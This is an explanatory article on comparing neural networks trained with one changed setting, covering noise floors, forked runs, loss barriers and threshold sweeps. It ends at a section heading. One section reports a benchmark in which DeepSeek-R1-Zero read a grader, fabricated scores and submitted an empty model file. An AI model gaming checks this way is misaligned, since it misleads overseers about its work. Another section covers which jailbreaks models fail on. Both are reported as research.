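# Minimal pairs of models: using training runs that differ in one setting to find mechanisms

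## What a minimal pair of models is

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and mean different things. English "bat" and "pat" differ only in their first consonant, so that consonant must carry the difference in meaning. Which differences matter depends on the language. Italian *pala* (shovel) and *palla* (ball) differ only in the length of the l, but lengthening an l in English doesn't produce a different word.

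Machine learning researchers can build something similar with neural networks. They train a network twice with the same data, architecture and code, but change one number in the training recipe. Sometimes the two networks then behave very differently. For example, one may solve problems that were not in its training data, while the other has only memorized its examples. Two such networks form a minimal pair of models. Since their recipes are nearly identical, comparing their internals is a promising way to find what produces the behavior.

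Unlike "bat" and "pat", which differ only in their first sound, two networks whose training recipes differ by one number usually end up with different values for almost all their weights. Much of the method's difficulty arises because the pair is minimal only in how it was made, while the investigator has to study the trained networks.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic controlled by numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce a measure of error. A run is one training of a model from start to finish. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in a run.

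A hyperparameter, or setting for short, is a value chosen before training starts. A common example is weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls every weight toward zero. The number of training problems can also be a setting. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial weights and the order of the data. Sibling runs have the same settings and differ only in seed or in hardware noise, such as differences in the order in which a chip adds numbers.

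Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely.

### Notation

Write θ(λ, s) for a trained model, where λ is the setting under study and s is the seed. The data, the architecture, the code and all the other settings stay fixed, so they drop out of the notation. Write B(θ) for the model's behavior, expressed as a number: accuracy on unseen problems, perhaps, or the share of answers that a judge rates as harmful. Two models θ(λ₁, s) and θ(λ₂, s), with λ₁ ≠ λ₂, form a minimal pair when

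|B(θ(λ₁, s)) − B(θ(λ₂, s))|

is large. Large means large next to the differences among sibling runs, |B(θ(λ₁, s)) − B(θ(λ₁, s′))|, which set the noise floor for B. If a new seed alone can move accuracy by 30 points, then a 30-point gap between two settings, seen in one pair, is weak evidence that the setting did anything.

*Model Zoos* (2022) is a dataset of populations of trained networks. One of its collections repeats the same ten seeds at every point of a hyperparameter grid, so a researcher can hold s fixed and vary λ. Another uses 1,000 different seeds with a single set of hyperparameters, so only s varies. Models with the same seed and initialization method start from the same weights, and they may follow similar paths early in training. This is mostly useful for a minimal pair, because a shared starting point should make the two networks easier to align, but the pair then provides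 evidence about only that starting point.

In research on language models, "minimal pair" usually means two inputs to one model. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces that use to Marvin and Linzen, who in 2018 took pairs of sentences that differed in one linguistic feature and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a later benchmark, holds 67,000 such pairs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which tests how language models hold the intermediate values of a calculation, still uses the term for inputs. Changing the input while θ stays the same shows what one finished model responds to. A minimal pair of models instead differs in θ and receives the same input, so comparing the two gives information about what training put into θ.

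### Why pairs near a threshold are attractive

Suppose that B is low when λ is small and high when λ is large, and that most of the change happens in a narrow band. The threshold is the value of λ in that band around which the typical outcome changes. If a researcher compared two models from far outside the band, trained with a weight decay of 0 and of 1, their behavior would differ, but so would the size of their weights, their speed of learning, their final training error and much else. Any of these might be responsible for the difference in behavior. Two models from either side of the threshold, at 0.10 and 0.12 (invented numbers), would still behave differently but would be nearly equal in most of those other respects.

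A line of calculus makes the argument more exact and also shows its limit. Let M be some internal quantity, such as the overall size of the weights, and suppose that the setting affects behavior through M, so that B = g(M(λ)). If both curves are smooth, then for a small step δ in the setting

ΔB ≈ g′(M) · M′(λ) · δ.

When δ is small, ΔB can be large only if M′ or g′ is large. If M′ is large, the internal quantity M changes steeply at the threshold and should stand out when someone compares the models. If g′ is large, M barely changes, but behavior is so sensitive to M that the small change has a large effect. This rules out anything that changes gently with λ and also affects behavior gently, which eliminates many candidate causes but still leaves more than one. A cause of the second kind is also easy to overlook, because it barely differs between the two models.

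The steepness may also come from the measurement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behavior), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review a dispute over sudden jumps in ability. Exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for near misses, can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. They think this explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous measures. Repeating the comparison with a continuous version of B would check for this with little extra work.

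A drawback of working close to a threshold is that runs that differ only in their seed may split into successes and failures (a bimodal outcome). The difference between the two models in a single pair may then come from the seed rather than the changed setting.

### Three claims that need different evidence

An activation is a value that the network computes partway through processing an input, so it changes from input to input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature, as Barez and colleagues define it, is a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A circuit is a part of the network's computation, made up of components or features and their connections, that contributes to some behavior.

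A study of a minimal pair can make up to three claims:

- **The setting changed the behavior.** This takes measurements of B over many seeds at both values of λ. Nobody has to look inside a model.
- **The internals differ.** This takes a comparison of activations, features or circuits, plus the same comparison between sibling runs to show how much difference is ordinary.
- **A particular internal difference produces the behavior.** This takes an intervention: change that one thing inside a model, leave the rest alone, and see whether the behavior moves as predicted.

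If two networks give different outputs for the same input, something inside them has to differ. But they may also differ in ways that don't affect the behavior. For example, a higher weight decay might shrink all the weights and, separately, push the network toward a different method of solving its task. Both differences would then appear in every pair, though only one would matter for the behavior. Training more seeds wouldn't reveal which one, because λ causes both, but intervening on the network's internals could, at least in principle.

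Barez and colleagues give an example of why differences found by comparing models are only hypotheses until someone tests them. Suppose a comparison finds a feature for "confessing previous faults" in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model may not use the feature for anything, and the original may still have a representation that could steer it toward confessing.

Several explanations may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could each reproduce a network's behavior perfectly, and that several algorithms matched its internal computation perfectly under causal tests. This is a serious problem for anyone who studies a single model. A minimal pair helps somewhat, because a circuit that is present and equally active in both models cannot by itself explain why they behave differently. How many explanations this rules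 out will depend on the case.

### A pair that is not minimal

A comparison of two real language models shows how strict the "minimal" requirement is. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, which the models carried out with a command shell and a Python interpreter. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. Taking a shortcut is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task.

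Of the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. In one episode, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its scores. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file.

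V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Their behavior differs sharply, but they differ in more than one setting. After pretraining, V3 went through a stage that consisted mainly of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The gap could come from the rewards, the lack of example answers, the choice of training tasks, or some mixture of these. Thaman says explicitly that the comparison is observational, not a "single-variable ablation", and takes it as strong evidence about training pipelines dominated by reinforcement learning, which seems right. Other companies' models show a similar difference (OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9% and its reasoning model o3 a rate of 11.8%), though those models may differ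 from each other in many more ways.

On harder versions of the same tasks, V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, so the ratio between them fell from about 23 to under 6. B(θ) is always behavior on a particular test, and how sharply the two models in a pair appear to differ can depend a good deal on the test.

Of the three claims, the benchmark addresses only the one about behavior, since Thaman did not examine the models' internals. The terminology is also unsettled. Thaman calls the contrast a "sibling comparison", where "sibling" means that the models share an architecture and pretraining, which is a much looser requirement than differing only in seed.

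### Reviewing a model by its changes

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) sketches the long history of comparing networks. Much of the earlier work scored the overall similarity of two networks' representations. Such a score can show that two networks have diverged, but not what changed.

Model diffing is the attempt to list what changed between two models. The name comes from software, where a "diff" shows the lines that differ between two versions of a program so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread all of it. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah, first described the problem in 2018. The hope was to make safety reviews easier by focusing on how a model had changed from one already in use.

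An early public account of model diffing appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post that Olah called "pretty accurate" in the comments. It describes model diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests applying it to a single model throughout training so that an overseer can inspect how the model is changing. LessWrong's topic page *Model Diffing* credits the post with introducing the phrase and Anthropic's interpretability team with popularizing it. The page also records a narrower sense of the term, which covers only the internal changes from fine-tuning.

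The idea suits fine-tuning because some evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure unchanged. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, for example, starts with a dictionary of features learned before fine-tuning, then trains it further to see how the features change.

Comparing a model before and after extra training doesn't isolate the cause of a behavior. The diff mixes whatever produced the behavior with everything else the training did, such as teaching a new answer format or a new subject. In a minimal pair, both models have had the extra training, but with one setting changed between them. Changes that would have happened at either value of the setting should appear in both models, so they largely drop out of the comparison. Starting both runs from the same checkpoint (forked runs) can remove still more unrelated differences.

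## Choosing what to vary and where the two runs split

Weight decay suits a minimal pair well because it can take any value from zero upward. A researcher can start with two values that are far apart and bring them closer together for as long as the runs still behave differently. An on-off setting, such as whether to include a certain layer or a stage of training, can't be narrowed this way, so the two runs differ in everything that setting changes.

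Many on/off settings can also be varied by degree. For example, a researcher can vary the weight of a penalty or the share of the training set made up of a certain kind of data. Intermediate values also make it easy to check a suspected internal cause later. If the behavior changes between 0.10 and 0.12 but the suspected cause changes between 0.4 and 0.5, the suspicion is probably wrong.

The setting also has to matter, and it's hard to know in advance which ones do. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies, which are networks that choose actions. The policies learned from recorded behavior in robotics, navigation and Atari games. There were ten learning algorithms and 114 datasets, with about 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset. For every setting h, Omi and colleagues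 computed the rank correlation ρ_h between the setting's value and the policy's final score, then turned it into a share of the total:

s_h = |ρ_h| / Σ_j |ρ_j|.

Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three settings. For VQ-BeT, the top three of its twelve settings accounted for a median of 74.5% of the total sensitivity, compared with 25% if all twelve had mattered equally. The important settings differed by algorithm. In the tasks with continuous actions, the most important setting was the discount factor (how much future rewards count) for one algorithm and the number of hidden units for another. In the Atari games, however, it was the learning rate (the size of each training step) for every algorithm. The most important setting also often changed between datasets, so a small sweep on the actual task is safer than copying a choice from someone else's task.

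Rank correlation understates the importance of a setting that works best in the middle of its range or that matters only in combination with another. It also measures how sensitive the final score is to a setting, but the study may be about a different behavior.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more across combinations of settings than across seeds in 92% of the 731 cases they examined. Among the best quarter of combinations, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A minimal pair is more like a comparison among those best combinations, because it changes one setting by a small step, often between two reasonable values.

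### What else the setting changes

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step turns the weights w into

w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The shrinkage at each step is ηλ, so someone who doubles the learning rate also doubles the pull toward zero. If the learning rate is the setting under study, halving λ at the same time keeps ηλ fixed. That technically changes two numbers in the recipe, but it may give a cleaner comparison than changing one.

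If weight decay is the setting under study, raising it has two side effects. It makes the weights smaller, so a step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion, and it may slow the fall in training error. Comparing the two models at equal training loss, rather than after equal numbers of steps, removes the difference in progress. To test the effect of weight size, a study can add a control arm, meaning a third run that reproduces a side effect without the setting itself. This run would use no weight decay, but after each step it would rescale the weights to the size they had in the weight-decay run. If it behaves like the weight-decay run, the size of the weights probably explains the effect of weight decay.

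Batch size, the number of examples that training averages over in each step, is harder to isolate. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, but they also mean fewer steps for the same number of examples. Ten passes through 12,800 examples take 4,000 steps with a batch of 32 but only 1,000 with a batch of 128. Training the second run for 4,000 steps would use four times as many examples. Since the runs can't match in both steps and examples, it makes sense to run one comparison with equal steps and another with equal examples. A difference in behavior that appears in both is hard to attribute to either steps or examples alone.

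A model trained with a penalty for moving away from a starting model, such as a KL penalty on the output distribution, may lack some new behavior simply because it has moved less and learned less of everything. One remedy is to continue the high-penalty run until it has moved as far as the low-penalty run. Another is to add a control arm that stops a low-penalty run early, at the distance the high-penalty run reached. If the penalty uses data that the other run never sees, the control arm needs that data too.

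Settings can also affect how much sibling runs differ. In *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) trained sets of small image classifiers that differed only in seed, at several learning rates and batch sizes. With lower learning rates and larger batches, the siblings had more similar activations and predictions. To compare runs at the same stage of progress, they stopped every run at an accuracy that all the settings could reach, which typically took extra runs to find. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that larger batches and a longer warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value) made training less sensitive to small disturbances, while weight decay made it more sensitive. Changing weight decay may therefore change how much sibling runs differ, as well as what the typical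 model is like.

Matching two models on too much can hide the effect being studied. Suppose weight decay produces a behavior by shrinking the weights. Two models matched on weight size would then no longer differ in that behavior. This would show that weight decay acts through weight size, but a careless reader might conclude that it has no effect. It's best to report the plain comparison first and the matched one beside it.

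### Forked runs and the loss barrier

Two runs may drift apart for unrelated reasons, even if the changed setting has no side effects. Forking limits this drift. The researcher trains one network to step k, copies it, and changes the setting in only one copy. Both models then share whatever the network learned before step k.

The question of how late to fork has a history in work on training noise. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied image classifiers at step k and trained both copies to the end with the same settings, but with different random data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then tested the networks that lie on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the trained copies and L is the loss or error, the barrier between them is

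max over α from 0 to 1 of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

If both copies have an error of 8% and the error along the line between them peaks at 60% at the midpoint, the barrier is 52 percentage points. A barrier of zero means, as *Model Merging* (2026) puts it, that the loss on the line never rises above the average of the endpoints. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed for noise by accepting any barrier under 2%.

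When the fork came at the very start of training, only the smallest network passed. For all the others, the error between the copies rose as high as random guessing. Later forks gave lower barriers, and the barrier disappeared once the fork came 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and about 20% of the way for the larger ResNet-50. Copies from a late fork have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller networks with full-length training after every fork. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

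*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a much deeper network and again found that later splits gave lower loss along the line. It also measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises around a point. As the split moved later, the loss barriers disappeared before the differences in curvature along the line did, so a pair can pass the usual test and still differ.

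These experiments varied the randomness. In a minimal pair, it should stay fixed after the fork so that both copies see the same examples in the same order. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) uses this design to study changes in the data, holding the noise fixed so that any instability must come from the data. The same reasoning applies when a setting changes instead of the data.

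A low barrier between the two models of a pair suggests that their weights still correspond, position by position, so that comparing them directly makes sense. Models trained separately may use the same parts in a different order or with rotated internal coordinates. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) matches up the weights of independently trained models before measuring the barriers between them.

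When the two runs fork late, the setting has less time to affect the model. If weight decay matters only in the first tenth of training, a fork at the halfway point will produce two models that behave alike, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that weight decay doesn't matter. Forking at several steps avoids this mistake and also shows roughly when the setting has its effect.

Splitting the runs very late can still affect the resulting models, though the effect may not show until after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six branches of a language model's pretraining run that differ only in the data they saw at the end. One branch's final data included safety material. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six refused harmful requests at similar rates, and the safety branch did not differ significantly from any of the others. After preference training,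 in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers, the safety branch refused significantly more than four of the other five. The ratio of variation between branches to variation between seeds (the F statistic) rose from 3.3 after fine-tuning to 16.4 after preference training.

### Why a shared seed is not enough

Many settings act from the start of training, so runs that differ in them can't split late. Giving both runs the same seed instead helps much less than one might expect.

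A seed doesn't control the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and that a graphics processor (GPU) may combine partial sums in a different order each time. Software that picks its algorithms automatically also introduces variation. Training can amplify these tiny errors.

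Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that noise from cuDNN, a low-level GPU library, affected results about as much as changing the initial weights, though most people would ignore it. They trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the cuDNN noise varied. In each case, two models classified 10% to 11% of the test images differently.

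To find the smallest change that would make two runs diverge, Summers and Dinneen altered a single weight by the smallest amount possible in a 32-bit number. After three passes through the data, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, both were close to 90%. When they repeated this with many different weights, the final models differed about as much as with any other source of variation.

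To find out when training is this sensitive, Kwok and colleagues removed all the randomness, so that two copies would otherwise stay identical, then disturbed one copy at a chosen step. Changing a single weight at the start produced a large barrier between the final networks. The same disturbances caused much smaller barriers when they came only 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order.

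Changing weight decay from 0.10 to 0.12 alters almost every weight at the first step, which is a far larger disturbance than changing a single bit. Two models trained from scratch at these values will therefore probably differ nearly as much as two models with identical settings but different seeds, whatever weight decay does, and even if they share a seed. Perfectly deterministic hardware would hide this problem without removing it. Rerunning the first model would give an exact copy, so the noise would appear to be zero even though the second model had drifted away by chance. A fair estimate of the noise requires reruns with different seeds or a small deliberate disturbance.

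Fine-tuning is generally more stable because it starts from pretrained weights. But Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining doesn't always help. On two of the language tasks they fine-tuned BERT on, the fully pretrained checkpoint produced larger barriers than earlier checkpoints. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model, on math problems. They suspect the cause is overfitting to the pretraining data, but they didn't establish this.

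Findings also appear to conflict on how long the sensitive period lasts. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the randomness differ. The final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as if it had differed from the start. According to Frankle and colleagues, networks of this general kind should be stable by this stage. Both results can hold because they concern different measures. Two networks can lie in the same low-loss region and still give different answers to particular images. Kwok and colleagues likewise found differences in representations between networks with no barrier between them. Linear connectivity is therefore a reason to expect a low noise floor, but the noise floor still has to be measured.

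### What a shared checkpoint adds: 150 language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of shared checkpoints with shared seeds in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They wanted to know whether two models trained in the same way would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

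Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. It includes 25 data recipes (choices of text sources and of how to filter and mix them), each with three one-billion-parameter models pretrained from different seeds. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts, and an automated judge labeled each response as a refusal or not. Each model's profile was its set of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and they measured the similarity of two models by the correlation between their profiles.

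With only 20 responses per prompt, the rates are noisy, so even two sets of responses from the same model would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues therefore divided each correlation r by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where the reliabilities ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's profile from one half of its responses agrees with its profile from the other half. For models sharing a pretraining run, a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945 give a corrected correlation of 0.930 / 0.945 ≈ 0.984.

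| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | all 25 recipes |
| The data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | all 25 recipes |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 | all 25 recipes |
| The recipe and the pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 | main recipe |
| The recipe and the initial weights | 0.822 | main recipe, partial reruns |
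| The recipe and the data order | 0.822 | main recipe, partial reruns |
| The recipe only, in the same set of partial reruns | 0.823 | main recipe, partial reruns |

Not sharing a pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes, and the drop from not sharing a run also appeared in smaller models with 150 and 300 million parameters.

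The reruns are the most relevant to minimal pairs. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one model from the main recipe twice, with the same seed, code and data order, and checked that the initial weights were bit-for-bit identical. On this recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814, same-seed reruns at 0.844, and models sharing a run at 0.985. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did. Short test runs showed that the weights began to differ at the first step. By the end of training, the first rerun was 94.4% as far from the original as a run with a different seed was.

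The switch from the original hardware to new machines doesn't seem to explain this. The two reruns, both trained on the new machines, correlated at 0.851 with each other, while the first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original. The 95% interval for the gap between these correlations is −0.001 to 0.023. Even if the gap is real, it's small compared with the difference between either correlation and 0.985.

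Two more runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. Neither showed a detectable gain over a run with different initial weights and a different data order. The intervals for these comparisons are narrow, about 0.008 on either side, but they account only for variation across prompts. Leaving out one of the four pretrained models at a time gave much larger standard errors, about 0.04 to 0.05, so the result is less certain than the intervals imply. A benefit as large as that of a shared checkpoint is still very unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

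The automated judge is the weakest part of the study. It counted many refusals as compliance, and correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. Such errors could make models that write nearly identical responses look more similar than they are. To check for this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Their labels gave a difference of 0.156 between models that shared a run and models that didn't, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same responses. The interval around the human figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero.

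The answer also depends on the behavior. The figures so far concern which prompts a model failed on. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models in overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. On harmless prompts, the same-seed reruns were slightly less alike than models from different seeds. A researcher therefore can't assume that the noise on one measure holds for another.

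### The noise floor and the excess difference

All this suggests a standard calculation. Let d be any measure of the difference between two models. It might be a gap in accuracy, the share of questions on which they disagree, or a distance between their activations. Write D(λ, λ′) for the average of d(θ(λ, s), θ(λ′, s′)) over pairs of runs with different seeds. In this notation, the noise floor at the original value of the setting is D(λ₀, λ₀). What the changed setting adds is the excess difference:

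D(λ₀, λ₁) − D(λ₀, λ₀).

The results from Chang and colleagues give a worked example, with the data recipe as the setting and d as one minus the correlation. Models from different recipes differ by 1 − 0.779 = 0.221, while models from the same recipe differ by 1 − 0.811 = 0.189. The excess is 0.032, so about 86% of the difference between two models with different recipes would have been there even if the recipe hadn't changed. Most of what a comparison of just two such models found would therefore not be due to the data.

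Suppose the two runs fork after pretraining and the researcher changes a setting of the safety training. Models that share a pretraining run differ by only 1 − 0.984 = 0.016. If the changed setting lowers their correlation to 0.95 (an invented figure), the difference is 0.050 and the excess is 0.034. That is almost the same excess as before, but it now makes up about two thirds of the total difference. A researcher who looks inside these two models is therefore much more likely to find something that the setting produced.

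When two runs fork from a shared checkpoint, it makes sense to give them the same seed too. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of twelve models from the same checkpoint with the same seed, changing only how the work was spread over the GPUs. The profiles correlated at 0.9999, and the weights ended about a quarter as far apart as they did with a new post-training seed. But 0.016 is still the safer noise floor, because changing a setting disturbs the run the way a new seed would.

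Forking the runs after pretraining also takes less compute. Pretraining one of these models again took about 745 GPU-hours, whereas the safety training took about 30. A researcher could make more than twenty forked siblings with the compute needed for one extra pretraining run.

The simple excess has a flaw when the two values of the setting produce different amounts of scatter, as weight decay may. Suppose each model is summed up by one number and d is the squared difference. Let the variance among siblings be 4 at λ₀ and 9 at λ₁, with the same average at both. Then D(λ₀, λ₁) = 4 + 9 = 13 and D(λ₀, λ₀) = 4 + 4 = 8. The excess is 5, although the typical model hasn't changed at all. Subtracting the average of both floors fixes this:

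D(λ₀, λ₁) − ½[D(λ₀, λ₀) + D(λ₁, λ₁)] = 13 − ½(8 + 18) = 0.

For squared differences, the corrected quantity equals the squared distance between the two averages. Computing it requires sibling runs at both values of the setting. The extra runs are worthwhile anyway, because a change in scatter can be interesting in itself.

A coarse choice of d can make the floor look lower than it is. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 100 small image classifiers and measured how confident each was in its answers. Some pairs of models had similar accuracy and disagreed on few answers, yet one model gave low-confidence answers much more often than the other. The researchers compared each model with the average of all its siblings. A minimal-pair study can use this comparison to choose which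 two models to examine in detail, since a model far from its siblings' average represents its setting poorly, even if its behavior is striking.

The number of models matters more than the number of pairs. Five siblings form ten pairs, but one odd model appears in four of them, so error bars should come from leaving out or resampling whole models. Even then, the average distance between siblings can be a misleading floor if the siblings fall into two clusters, as they often do near a threshold, because the average matches neither the small distances within a cluster nor the large distance between the two.

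## Finding the threshold with many random seeds

When runs that differ only in random seed can either succeed or fail, one run at each value of the setting gives little information about where the threshold lies. A researcher needs several seeds per value to estimate how often runs succeed there.

### Designing the sweep

It's best to choose the behavioral measure, and the training step at which to take it, before training starts, because someone who picks a measure after seeing the results can often find one that jumps. A pass-or-fail measure needs a continuous one beside it. The measure can also record something other than how good a run is, such as which of two algorithms a network uses for modular addition.

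Next comes a coarse sweep. Weight decay might take the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with three seeds at each. If most runs fail at 0.01 and most succeed at 0.1, the researcher tries values in between and adds seeds as the interval shrinks. A logistic curve fitted to the results then gives an estimate of the threshold:

P(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln λ − ln λ_c) / w)).

Here P is the probability that a run succeeds, λ_c is the value at which half of the runs succeed, and w is the width of the transition. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, used the midpoint of such a curve to locate the number of training problems above which a model that rewards itself tends to collapse. The fit uses every run in the sweep, so a few odd seeds at one value have less effect on the estimate.

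Repeatedly halving the interval with one run at each midpoint saves compute, but a single failed run can send the search into the wrong half permanently. If 80% of runs succeed at some midpoint, a single run there will fail and misdirect the search one time in five. Taking the majority of five runs lowers that risk to about 6%.

Using the same seed for every run doesn't solve the problem, because the boundary for a single seed may not be clean. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained tiny networks, with one hidden layer of 16 units, over fine grids of values for two learning rates, keeping the initial weights and data the same within each grid. The boundary between runs that converged and runs that diverged was fractal, with new detail at every scale across more than ten orders of magnitude. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*,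 found a similar pattern in a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with 95,973 weights, and concluded that the boundary is "not a simple threshold".

Near such a boundary, a run might converge at one learning rate, diverge at a slightly higher one and converge again at one higher still. Any two neighboring runs with different outcomes would technically form a minimal pair, but changing the setting would have had much the same effect as changing the seed. Both studies tested only whether training converges, so other boundaries, such as the one between memorizing and generalizing, may be much simpler. Averaging over seeds would probably blur the fine detail anyway, which is another reason to define the threshold by a success rate.

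The plot should show every run as its own dot. A mean accuracy of 50% could come from ten runs at 50%, or from five at 0% and five at 100%, and the two cases need different explanations.

### Three causes of a sudden jump

Suppose a researcher trains one network at each of five values of a setting, and the first three fail while the last two succeed. There could be a true threshold, below which nearly all runs fail and above which nearly all succeed. The ability might instead improve smoothly with the setting, and only look sudden because it is measured as pass or fail. Or each run might end in one of two states, with the setting gradually changing the odds of each.

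The dispute over the role of measurement began with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities for which performance is near-random up to a critical scale and well above random after it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces most such jumps. Suppose a model gets each token (a word, part of a word or digit) right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For five tokens:

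| Probability of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact-match accuracy stays low at first and then climbs fast. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when models from the GPT-3 family did arithmetic. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps they examined disappeared. Small test sets can also hide progress, since a test of 100 questions can't measure an accuracy of 0.1%. When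 they used more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

Some jumps survive this check. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Such a jump may still occur without a sudden change in any single part of the network. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which gradual changes in many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) combined to produce a sharp transition.

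A success rate that rises gradually can look like a threshold. Suppose the rates at the five values are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each value, the chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success is 57%. The switch could fall in any of the four gaps between values, so a second researcher using new seeds might report a different threshold with equal confidence.

Running many seeds at each setting can distinguish these explanations. If there is a true threshold, runs with the same setting agree, and their scores all jump when the setting crosses a particular value. If the metric causes the jump, runs with the same setting also agree, but their scores on a continuous measure change gradually with the setting. If the setting changes the odds of success, the runs at each value form two clusters, and the successful cluster's share grows as the setting changes. Real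 cases can combine these patterns.

### Hundreds of seeds at each model size

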